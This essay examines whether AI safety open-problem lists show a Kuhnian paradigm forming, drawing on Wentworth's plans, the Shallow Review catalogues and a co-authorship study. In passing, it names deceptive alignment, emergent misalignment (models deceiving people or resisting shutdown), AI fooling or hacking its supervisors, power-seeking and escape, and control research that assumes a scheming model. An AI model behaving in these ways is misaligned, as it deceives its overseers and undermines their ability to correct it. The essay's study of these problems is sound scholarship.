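# Open-problem lists in AI safety: do they show a paradigm forming?

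## Open-problem lists and Kuhn's idea of a paradigm

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing something their designers never intended. Since 2016, people in the field have published many open-problem lists, which name unsolved problems their authors think the field should work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and well-known list, had five entries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has at least ten, though it covers only one part of the field, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The longer list raises the question of whether researchers have spent the decade settling on a set of problems or adding new ones.

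The number of entries on a list doesn't show whether a paradigm is forming, because a list can grow when researchers split an agreed problem into pieces small enough to work on or when newcomers add their own concerns. Comparing entries is also difficult. Scalable oversight, for example, appears on both lists. In 2016 the phrase referred to training a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* it refers to oversight that still works once AI agents outpace their human evaluators and work across more subjects than those evaluators know. Both fit a common definition, supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily or cheaply judge themselves. Whether they count as one problem or two related ones depends on how finely one divides problems, and anyone comparing lists has to make that choice repeatedly.

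In Kuhn's philosophy of science, a paradigm is the set of shared achievements, concepts and standards that a research community uses to decide what to work on and what counts as a solution. If separate lists of open problems increasingly include the same problems, AI safety may be acquiring a paradigm.

### What an open-problem list is for

A literature survey reports what researchers have done, and a reader can check it against the publications. An open-problem list covers unfinished work, so it depends on its authors' judgement of what is worth doing. One document often contains both. For example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reviews how agents fail and what engineers can do about it, and has a separate section for open problems. A research agenda adds a plan for working on the problems, and usually a view of how solving them would reduce risk.

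Open-problem lists help to recruit researchers, because a student entering the field can pick a problem and start. They also define what the field includes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists both deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves safely under evaluation while concealing other objectives, and memory systems that comply with data protection law. Someone who thinks of AI safety as preventing catastrophe would be unlikely to group those two problems together.

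Open-problem lists also direct money, sometimes as a stated aim. In 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reasoning that research and development would be more effective with a ranked set of technical areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the result as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), gives its purpose as driving public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities. People who write a document for that purpose have a reason to present their field as united, so a list may be an attempt to create agreement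 as well as a record of it.

### Schools, exemplars and the case of electricity

AI safety researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science does its daily work under a paradigm, which a young science lacks. On his account, an achievement creates a paradigm when it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

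Before that happens, a field consists of competing schools. Each has its own view of the subject and its own favourite observations, and either explains other observations with improvised additions or leaves them for later. A writer on optics before Newton had no common body of belief to rely on, and so "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Kuhn was willing to call such people scientists, but he thought the net result of their activity was something less than science.

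Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. He conceded this in a 1969 postscript, reporting that a sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of it, and then separated two main senses. The broader one is the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. The narrower one, which he called an exemplar, is a concrete solved problem that the community accepts as the model for further work. Kuhn thought the exemplar was philosophically the deeper of the two.

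Electricity is one of Kuhn's examples. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and the production of charge by rubbing to be the basic phenomena, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which was a recent discovery. Others put attraction and repulsion on an equal footing but had just as much trouble with conduction. Still others began from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through certain materials, and struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. Most of these experimenters read one another's work, but they disagreed about which effects a theory had to explain, and even about which effects were electrical. For example, almost none of the early catalogues of electrical facts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass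 rod bounces off again, because the compilers thought the bounce was mechanical.

Investigators who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. An experimenter would hold a glass vial of water in one hand, let the water touch a conductor hanging from an electrostatic generator, take the vial away, then touch the water with the free hand and get a severe shock. At least two investigators independently invented the resulting device, the Leyden jar, in the 1740s, and Kuhn thought that somebody exploring nature at random might never have found it. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar. In his theory, electricity is a single fluid, a charged body has too much or too little of it, and one side of the jar gains what the other loses. His success with the jar was the best argument for the theory, which won over most of the next generation even though it never quite explained why two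 negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Afterwards, electricians stopped rearguing first principles. They built special equipment, studied a few chosen effects in detail, and increasingly wrote short articles for one another instead of books for the educated public. Earlier investigators had measured electrical force with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb already believed that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he knew to build an apparatus for measuring the force between point charges, and he used it to find the law named after him. The French electrician Nollet, who held to an older theory, lived to see himself, in Franklin's words, "the last of his Sect".

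Two details of this story are relevant to open-problem lists. First, a field can transform itself while its list of topics hardly changes. By Kuhn's account, electricians added few new kinds of phenomena to their inventory in the half-century after 1740, yet the writings of Coulomb and his contemporaries seem further from Franklin's than Franklin's do from those of the sixteenth century. Second, Franklin's success did not end all dispute. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids, and electricians remained divided for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid theory from the two-fluid theory, and both camps carried on with the same research.

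### Puzzles, anomalies and crisis

Kuhn called research within an accepted paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of a paradigm is to supply those puzzles. A puzzle in this sense must have a solution, or researchers must at least have good reason to assume it does. Half the pieces drawn at random from two mixed jigsaws may be impossible for anyone to assemble. By this standard, finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle, however important it is. Kuhn adds that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that the community cannot state with the paradigm's tools.

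A puzzle also has rules about what counts as a solution. Kuhn's example is a man who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. He must show, from established optical theory, that the numbers his instrument attaches to the lines of the spectrum are the ones that enter the theory as wavelengths. If he cannot, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. Scientists can keep such rules through decades of failed attempts. In the eighteenth century, they repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the inverse-square law at short distances, which would have defined a new puzzle. Most kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully.

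An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm led researchers to expect. When important anomalies persist, the community may enter a crisis. Astronomers working in Ptolemy's tradition could always remove a given error by adjusting his system of compounded circles, but correcting one error tended to produce another elsewhere. Over the centuries, the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. Similarly, by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory of combustion as chemists studying gases. Even in a crisis, Kuhn held, scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

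Kuhn remarks that research in a crisis comes to resemble the research of the competing schools before any paradigm. This makes it hard to judge a field's stage of development by the number of its rival theories, because a young field and an old one in trouble can look much alike. Kuhn was also writing about physics, chemistry and the other natural sciences, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not see the same pattern in the social sciences. AI safety is not quite a natural science or a social science.

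### Three things a field can agree on

Kuhn wrote that a scientist who learns a paradigm acquires "theory, methods, and standards together, usually in an inextricable mixture". We have no reason to expect these to develop together in a field that may not have a paradigm yet, so it is better to ask separately whether researchers agree on which problems matter, which methods are worth trying, and what would count as a solution.

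For problems, convergence means that successive or separate lists come to name the same problems in the same sense. Fragmentation means that different groups name different problems, or use one name for different things. Published descriptions of AI safety already differ on how far researchers agree about the field's problems. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on the term, says that the field has no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, but does have a generally agreed cluster of phenomena and problems. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* is more pessimistic. It says that researchers disagree about the nature of the alignment problem itself (roughly, how to make an AI system pursue what people want), and that organisations build their agendas on very different formulations of it. Both can be right if researchers share a set of headings but disagree about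 precisely what each one covers.

Methods converge when rival groups agree on which techniques are worth trying and can build on one another's results. They fragment when each group develops its own tools and considers the others' irrelevant. Early electrical researchers who did not think electricity was a fluid, for example, had no reason to try bottling it. Groups can share methods without agreeing on theory. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared the law of constant proportions and the use of combining weights while disputing, sometimes vehemently, whether atoms existed.

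Convergence on solutions is more demanding, because groups with different outlooks must accept the same result as settling a problem, even if they had hoped for another answer. In a fragmented field, a result that satisfies one group does not persuade the next. AI safety has a difficulty here that Coulomb did not have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents take over alignment research and assemble evidence that each new generation of systems is safe. It argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers have to work on proxies, and the resulting case for safety could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Those researchers would be in the position of the man with the optical instrument, who has numbers but no accepted theory connecting them with what he wanted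 to measure. The argument concerns systems far more capable than people, and it is weaker where a failure is easy to observe.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* shows how uneven agreement of this kind can be within a single list. Its entry on prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in text an AI system reads, asks for defences with formal guarantees, which at least indicates what a solution would look like. But the paper also lists as open problems a precise definition of alignment for agents that act over many steps, and standard benchmarks for alignment over tasks lasting hours or days. Because the meaning of the central term and the test for success are still open, two groups could endorse every entry and still disagree about whether anyone had solved one.

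Open-problem lists are fairly good evidence of which problems a field recognises and weaker evidence of its methods. They are poor evidence of its standards unless they include criteria for what counts as a solution to each problem.

### Why it matters to people who fund research

Kuhn called normal science "a highly cumulative enterprise". Researchers who enter a field with an accepted textbook can begin where the textbook ends, whereas in a field of competing schools they first have to choose a school and defend the choice, and much of their work may be of no use to the other schools. If this is right, the same grant should add more reliably to a field's results once the field has a shared framework.

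This point conflicts with a common rule of thumb in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The rule is to prefer neglected causes, because each extra dollar is assumed to achieve less than the one before. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* expresses this assumption in a simple model, where a cause's impact is a factor for its importance and tractability multiplied by ln *r*, and *r* is the resources already committed. One more unit is then worth that factor divided by *r*, so doubling a cause's funding halves the value of the next dollar. The essay then gives a reason to doubt that the assumption holds generally. In a competitive market, a firm whose costs fall as it grows will keep growing until they stop falling. A field of research has no such mechanism, since donors may never notice that returns are rising, so it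 can stay small for a long time even when each extra unit of effort would achieve more than the last.

Donny Feng makes a related case for S-shaped returns, which rise at first and flatten later, using solar energy and alternative proteins as examples. Neither essay is about AI safety, and Kuhn gives historical cases but doesn't measure output per researcher. Still, his account suggests that one way research could reach the steep part of such a curve is for people to stop arguing over foundations and start adding to one another's work.

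A shared framework also carries the risk that a community becomes efficient at solving the wrong puzzles, and the problems that researchers cannot state within it may be the dangerous ones. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* suggests that the variety of problem formulations may therefore be a strength, since it leads researchers to cover more ground. A funder who believes that the field has a sound framework has good reason to pay for many more people to work within it. One who believes that researchers agree only on the headings would probably do better to fund several approaches and look for work that could impress people who started out in other schools, as Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did.

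## The case for convergence and the case for fragmentation

AI safety researchers may be converging on a common set of problems, in which case a paradigm will probably follow, or they may share little more than a vocabulary. Whether a funder should back one framework or several rival approaches depends on which of these views they accept.

### The case for convergence

Pieced together from several people's writings, the argument for convergence goes like this:

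1. Researchers who start from different places keep arriving at the same core problems, such as scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour.
2. Large international groups can agree on priorities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published one such statement in July 2026.
3. Worries that people could once only argue about, such as AI that deceives its supervisors, have become experiments that many groups can run.
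4. When researchers reach the same problem from different directions, that is "a standard hallmark of a proto-paradigm", as the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022).
5. AI safety is therefore on its way to a paradigm, even if it does not have one yet.

The argument can hold while researchers are still settling their concepts. *Pre-paradigmatic* describes broad agreement on problems, and researchers are still looking for basic definitions. The research group Dovetail, which works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are), words many of its problems as attempts to find a definition or clear up a confusion. But it is hard to tell whether two people looking for a definition are working on the same problem. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth's examples of open questions include whether an E. coli bacterium is an agent and whether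 it has goals. Two researchers can both want a definition of "agent" and disagree about whether it should cover bacteria, much as early researchers of electricity disagreed about which effects were electrical.

The claim about experiments has better support. In a forum reply to a gloomy account of alignment research, one commenter pointed out that several groups were working on mechanistic interpretability and several on scalable oversight, and that both areas had grown substantially within a couple of years. The commenter also described how convergence could happen without anyone planning it. Promising directions attract people, while a direction that has failed for years to win over anyone but its inventor is probably not very productive. And as AI systems improve, their failures become easier to see, so theoretical approaches should turn into practical ones that researchers can test and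 revise. This is plausible, though researchers may also choose a direction because it pays well or because papers on it are easy to write. The commenter also acknowledged that the two sides disagreed about how valuable interpretability and scalable oversight are.

Emergent misalignment is a good example of a worry that researchers turned into an experiment. They found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, such as by deceiving people, resisting shutdown or giving harmful advice it wasn't trained to give. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, lists 17 pieces of work on the subject from a single year. Different groups can produce this striking effect for themselves and then try to explain it, as early researchers of electricity did with the Leyden jar.

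### Wentworth's forecasts

Wentworth put dates on his forecasts of convergence and has published an update on his plans every year since, so readers can check whether and how one proponent's view has changed.

*The Plan* predicted that by about the end of 2026, five years after it was written, alignment work would move from a "basically-preparadigmatic state", in which researchers don't know what questions to ask or what tools to use, to a "basically-paradigmatic" one with a general roadmap and toolset. As a fallback, its author expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, but he was less sure whether anyone else would adopt it. A framework that nobody else adopts is not a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, so the fallback would not count as success for the field.

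A year later, Wentworth thought the paradigm was forming somewhat faster than he had expected. He said that three theorists, Paul Christiano, Scott Garrabrant and himself, had ended up working on roughly the same problem, which he described as "abstraction, ontology identification, whatever you want to call it". Loosely, this means identifying the concepts an AI system uses internally and matching them to things in the world. He thought interpretability researchers were approaching the problem experimentally, and he gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks as its main work.

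Wentworth's evidence was thin. When a reader asked which part of Garrabrant's work counted as the same problem, he replied that Garrabrant had not published much on it and that the two had discussed it in person, but not recently. He also thought that many interpretability researchers had yet to accept his framing of their subject. In another reply, he said he had some ability to steer the field, for instance by "creating public knowledge of various useful lines of alignment research converging". He may still be right that the research is converging, but because he saw publicizing convergence as a way to steer the field, his announcement of it is not a neutral observation.

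In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argued, without returning to the forecast, that very different approaches get stuck on the same subproblem, whatever their supporters think they are working on. Reading an AI's goals off its internals requires knowing which structures in the network represent concepts. Developing a theory of agents that copy themselves requires defining what makes one thing a copy of another, and improving on moral philosophy requires defining its terms precisely. In Wentworth's view, all of these projects need a theory of abstraction. If he is right, the field has a common problem that could be missing from most of its lists.

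By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon become paradigmatic. In 2021 he had given his plan better than even odds, but he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and intended to do more of the work himself. In *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), he kept the plan mostly the same and did not mention the forecast again.

This is only weak evidence against convergence in general, because Wentworth had predicted convergence on the problem he thought central, and researchers may have converged on something else. In 2024, for instance, he complained that interpretability researchers were concentrating on language models when they should have been studying image models, so even by his account they shared an object of study.

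### The case for fragmentation

The opposing argument also has several sources:

1. The field has "nearly no ratchet", as the compilers of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* put it in 2023. Researchers have no common knowledge of who is working on what and why, or of which ideas people have abandoned or renamed.
2. The main approaches rest on incompatible assumptions about what AI systems will be like.
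3. Researchers use the same words, above all "alignment", for different problems.
4. They belong to separate communities that seldom write papers together.
5. People in that position can all name the same problems without having a framework in common.
6. AI safety is therefore still a collection of schools.

Much of the evidence comes from later editions of the same review. For 2025, the compilers gathered about 3,300 candidate links from preprints, forums, conferences and the publications of some 120 safety researchers. According to *Methodology*, a language model made a first selection, which people then reviewed and reclassified by hand. This left about 800 links, sorted into roughly 70 research agendas. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew. Even so, a member of one of the groups covered found that the entry on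 its work gave invented titles for its papers.

The catalogue had about 200 links in 2023 and 300 in 2024, but growth in the field cannot explain most of the increase since then. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would become fewer than 300 in two years. The compilers say they also searched harder.

Seventy agendas are not seventy problems, either. What makes something an agenda, according to the compilers, is "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so two agendas may be rival attempts at one problem. To show what the agendas might achieve, the compilers matched them to 13 "orthodox" problems from a list that a researcher known as davidad published in 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the results:

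| Problem | Agendas matched |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| An AI has reasons to seek power and protect itself, whatever its goals | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
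| An AI has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Each of the other six problems | 0 to 4 |

An agenda can match several problems. The three problems with the most matches account for 79 of the 128 matches, or about 62%, which someone arguing for convergence could fairly cite. No agenda matches the problem that a plan good enough to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

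But the matches are the compilers' best guesses about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, and the researchers involved might describe their aims quite differently. The compilers also call the list "noncanonical" and attribute it to one particular view of the field. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they could not match any of the list's problems to iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs. They wrote that this agenda implicitly questions the list's framing, and they estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on it full time.

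Iterative alignment and AI control also start from very different assumptions. In the compilers' reconstruction, supporters of iterative alignment assume that making a model capable is harder than making it aligned, and that a model cannot easily deceive people without practice. Control researchers assume, for the purpose of their work, that the model is misaligned and actively trying to get around the safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. A result that reassures the first group may be irrelevant to the second. Still, different assumptions need not produce separate schools. A company can train a model to behave well and also monitor it in case the training failed, and Arb Research lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the organisations working on control.

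The compilers have also struggled with the overall structure of their catalogue. In 2024 they divided it mainly into work on understanding models and work on controlling them. Much of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", and they concluded that either their taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong shape for the field. In 2025 they divided it mainly into black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour from the outside, and white-box work, which examines its internals. They also tried grouping the papers with software, but the results were poor.

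This is weak evidence, because the compilers may have reorganised the catalogue for convenience, and the clustering may have failed because of the software. They mention more specialised techniques that they were still considering. They also remark that the 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based and more about solution type". If that describes the field and not just the new way of sorting, researchers are grouping themselves less around leaders and more around techniques, as one would expect if schools were declining.

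### Separate communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and the harms that AI does now. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and just 609 matched both.

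Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. When they relabelled the authors at random, the figure was very rarely that high. They also found that a chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

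The 83.1% figure may overstate how divided the network is, because 51% of its 4,564 authors had a mixed record and it is not clear how the study counted them. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. Suppose there were *x* collaborations between the two groups, and every other collaboration was within one group. The two percentages then imply about 2.77*x* collaborations within safety and 2.14*x* within ethics, which together make up 4.92*x* of a total of 5.92*x*, or 83.1%. Because this matches the reported figure, Roytburg and Miller probably either left the mixed authors out of the count or assigned them to one side. If they left them out, the figure describes only specialists, and the network as a whole is less divided.

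The claim that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two, but they still lie on 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the network's general structure.

Co-authorship also measures only who works with whom, and people can share ideas without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller think that the divide between AI safety and AI ethics persists despite considerable overlap in subject matter. They pair interpretability with the ethicists' concern for transparency, and scalable oversight with accountability. They see almost no overlap in standards, since safety researchers attack models to provoke catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting for bias. The case for fragmentation predicts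 this combination of similar problems and different tests of success. But the combination counts against a paradigm in AI safety only if AI ethics is part of the same field, and many people on both sides would say that it isn't.

Some insiders see several camps even among people whose main concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter listed five clusters outside the circle around effective altruism and its offices: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), people around the campaign group PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who approach safety through politics and the interaction of many agents, and people around Anthropic.

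The commenter belonged to the political and multi-agent cluster, admitted that it was not yet well defined, and did not claim that the Anthropic cluster had a coherent worldview. Some of the differences are about strategy. The commenter thought people in the Anthropic cluster were more favourable to racing to build advanced AI, whereas PauseAI campaigns to stop the race. People can disagree completely about strategy and still agree on which technical problems are unsolved.

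### Where the readings part

Supporters of both readings could accept nearly all of these facts. They disagree about five further questions, the first of which is whether the lists overlap. The answer depends partly on how finely one divides the problems. More than 60% of the matches in the 2025 review fall under three of davidad's 13 headings, but the same work can also be divided into about 70 agendas.

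Overlap between open-problem lists means little unless the lists use the same terms in the same sense. The 2024 review quotes Grietzer and Jha, who would drop the word "alignment" because people use it for six different aims. These include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, getting an AI to solve problems as specified, and protecting human agency. The aims are distinct, since an AI could solve problems exactly as specified and still leave people with less control over their lives.

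Whether problems get solved also matters, since a problem can appear on list after list because nobody makes progress on it. In a converging field, some problems should disappear because researchers accept a solution, and narrower ones should take their place. The 2025 review has a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas, but an agenda can end up there because its researchers moved on. Wentworth's recent work shows how hard it can be to agree on success. His main result is a theory of "natural latents", which is meant to capture the concepts that very different minds would form of the same environment. He wrote at the end of 2025 that one could reasonably call it the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem of abstraction. One commenter on that update thought the theory was too simple and "probably basically useless".

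If ten groups arrive at the same problem separately, that is much better evidence of convergence than if nine of them took it from the tenth. Borrowing is easy to find. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the Shallow Review used davidad's list instead of drawing up its own.

Finally, surveys are a useful check on whether researchers agree, because a joint document can hide disagreements that its signatories would admit to in private. But the results depend heavily on who answers. The comment about five clusters was part of an argument over a survey of people attending a meeting on existential risk. One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One attendee thought about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented.

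## Whether agreement on problems amounts to a paradigm

The argument that converging lists show a paradigm forming requires three assumptions. The first is that open-problem lists overlap more than they used to. The second is that they overlap because researchers have independently judged the same problems important, rather than copying one another or picking up a fashionable phrase. The third is that such agreement usually appears shortly before a paradigm or as a result of one. Readers can check the first by comparing the lists and, with more work, the second by tracing where the entries came from. The third is a claim about how sciences develop, and if it is false, even a perfect match between all the lists would be little evidence that a paradigm is forming.

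The strength of the inference depends on how often fields agree on their problems without getting a paradigm. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the overlap = odds before × P(overlap if a paradigm is forming) ÷ P(overlap if not)

If nine in ten fields on their way to a paradigm have open-problem lists that overlap heavily, and so do six in ten fields that will stay divided, then seeing heavy overlap multiplies the odds that a paradigm is forming by 1.5. Someone who started at 50% should move to 60%. If only one in ten divided fields had such overlap, the same person should move to 90%.

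Nobody has measured either figure, and Kuhn offers little help with the second. His examples of early disagreement include the study of motion before Aristotle, heat before Joseph Black and historical geology before James Hutton. All of these fields later acquired a paradigm. He left open which parts of social science had done so, but did not look for fields that agreed on their problems and stayed divided.

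### Which comes first

Kuhn gives two accounts of which comes first, agreement on problems or a paradigm. In one passage, he writes that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that people in the field already consider acute. On this account, agreement comes first, so overlapping lists show that a field has met one condition for a paradigm, but not that anyone is close to providing one.

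Rival schools also need to agree on only a few problems. Two schools that share three entries may be nearer to a paradigm than two that share thirty, if both would be impressed to see those three solved. The decisive problem may also be a new one, as the Leyden jar was for Franklin, which could not have been on a list of open problems in electricity from 1735.

A paradigm can also come before the problems. Kuhn says that a community acquires with its paradigm a way of choosing problems that it can assume have solutions, and that it dismisses others as metaphysical, as another discipline's business, or as too problematic to be worth the time. Newton's theory implied that one constant governs the attraction between all masses, but it took a century for anyone to build apparatus that could measure it. Kuhn argues that few people would have thought of measuring it, and nobody would have done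 so, without a theory that defined the quantity and guaranteed a stable answer.

A new paradigm can also lead researchers to drop an unsolved problem. Seventeenth-century physicists wanted to explain everything by particles pushing on one another, so Newton and many of his successors looked, without success, for a mechanical cause of gravity. By the middle of the eighteenth century, as Kuhn tells it, almost everyone had accepted that attraction was simply a property of matter, and the search stopped. Chemists before Lavoisier had to explain why metals resemble one another, and they could do so with the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier's chemistry had no explanation, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not hold such gaps against a theory. Scientists later returned to both questions, so they had been reasonable ones to ask.

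If a paradigm determines which problems researchers work on, the lists should change a great deal when one arrives. Old entries should disappear unsolved, and new ones should appear that nobody could have stated before. A decade of lists with the same headings would then suggest that no paradigm had arrived. But if researchers agree on problems before they have a paradigm, the same stability would be encouraging, because it would show the field settling on the problems that a future paradigm must solve.

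The two orders are compatible if they describe successive stages. Researchers first share a few pressing worries, and later work on problems that an impressive achievement has led them to see. Early agreement should therefore be on broad problems stated in ordinary language, such as how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its users, and later agreement on narrow questions that only people who know the theory can understand. This makes the wording of the shared entries better evidence of a paradigm than their number.

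### The revision of 1969

In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn gave up the idea that immature fields have no paradigms. He granted that each of the competing schools in a field's early period has one, and held that the field matures when the nature of its paradigm changes. Researchers can do normal science only with a mature paradigm, which gives them challenging puzzles, clues to the solutions and an assurance that a sufficiently clever person will succeed.

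The weaker sense of "paradigm" makes it too easy to say that AI safety has one, since each of its schools has one in that sense. A better test is whether a capable newcomer can take a problem from an open-problem list, work on it with good reason to expect a solution, and recognise the solution when they reach it. Ten lists could all include detecting deception without giving any reason to think the problem can be solved as stated.

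The postscript also deals with a circularity in the book, which had defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share and a community as people who share a paradigm. Kuhn proposed identifying communities first, by who attends specialised conferences, who sees whose drafts and who cites whom, and then looking for their paradigms. He expected to find groups of perhaps a hundred people, with the ablest scientists belonging to several. He also conceded that the name of a subject need not correspond to a community. There was no physics community, for example, until parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged in the mid-nineteenth century.

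A paradigm may therefore be easier to find in a single specialty than in AI safety as a whole, since it could form there and make little difference to the rest of the field. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, has argued that interpretability already has one. Someone who compares only lists covering the entire field could easily miss a paradigm of this kind.

### Hilbert's problems

Hilbert's famous list of open problems in mathematics, *Mathematical Problems* (1900), contains 23 problems, ten of which he presented to an international congress in Paris. Before listing them, he required that a solution be provably correct in a finite number of steps, from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. He also thought that every mathematician shared a conviction, which nobody had proved, that any definite problem can be settled, sometimes by proving that what people were trying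 to do is impossible, as with squaring the circle. He compared a new problem to a twig that bears fruit only when someone grafts it carefully onto the old stem of established results.

Hilbert's audience already had a standard of proof, a large body of accepted results and confidence that the problems had answers, so he only had to choose the problems. People who write a list to found or unite a field may have to name the problems before anyone has agreed on how to recognise a solution.

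The eighth of Hilbert's problems includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument, rather than as a conventional paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had checked it with several programs. Because programs could check the proof, Alpöge did not have to win over a rival school of number theorists, and nobody had to trust him or Claude.

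No experimental science has a test as decisive as this, so it would be unfair to hold AI safety to it. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers also face a difficulty of their own, because they need evidence that a system will not do certain things, even in untested situations and perhaps while the system is hiding what it would do. A capable system can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can settle the matter. Navaie proposes clinical research as a more modest model. Clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient, but agreed rules of evidence still make claims about a treatment more reliable and easier to contest. Standards of that kind could be enough for a paradigm.

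Hilbert's list was less orderly than its reputation suggests. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, points out that several of the problems are really areas or programmes. The last one asks for further development of the calculus of variations, which one could ask of any branch of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem appear in Hilbert's introduction but not in his list. He treated applied mathematics poorly and left out matrix theory and mathematical statistics, which were not yet mainstream but later helped solve some of his problems.

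Vague or lopsided lists of open problems are poor evidence that a field is immature. For example, mathematicians could think that Hilbert chose his problems badly and still agree on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Do alignment researchers need a paradigm?

Some alignment researchers have doubted that they should want a single paradigm. Adam Shimi, who has written about how the field produces knowledge, complained that he could place a new piece of alignment research only by looking at its author and a few keywords. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, a trained reader can usually tell what type of result a paper contains and how it fits into the field, whoever wrote it. Shimi saw this as a benefit of having a paradigm, but he argued against choosing one for alignment.

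Shimi proposed starting from a deliberately vague aim, to make AIs well-behaved, and sorting research by its relation to that aim. Some researchers study what "AIs" should refer to, based on which systems people will actually build. Others study what "well-behaved" should mean, and others look for solutions given some answer to both questions. Shimi argued that if the field settled on definitions now, researchers might work towards the wrong goal. He also argued that if it focused only on understanding one basic concept, such as agency, the work could take decades, because a field's first paradigm is usually ill-suited to the questions people later consider fundamental.

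Shimi's scheme is useful for comparing lists. Two entries describe the same problem only if they concern similar AI systems and similar standards of behaviour. By this test, the 2016 version of scalable oversight and the version in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* are different problems.

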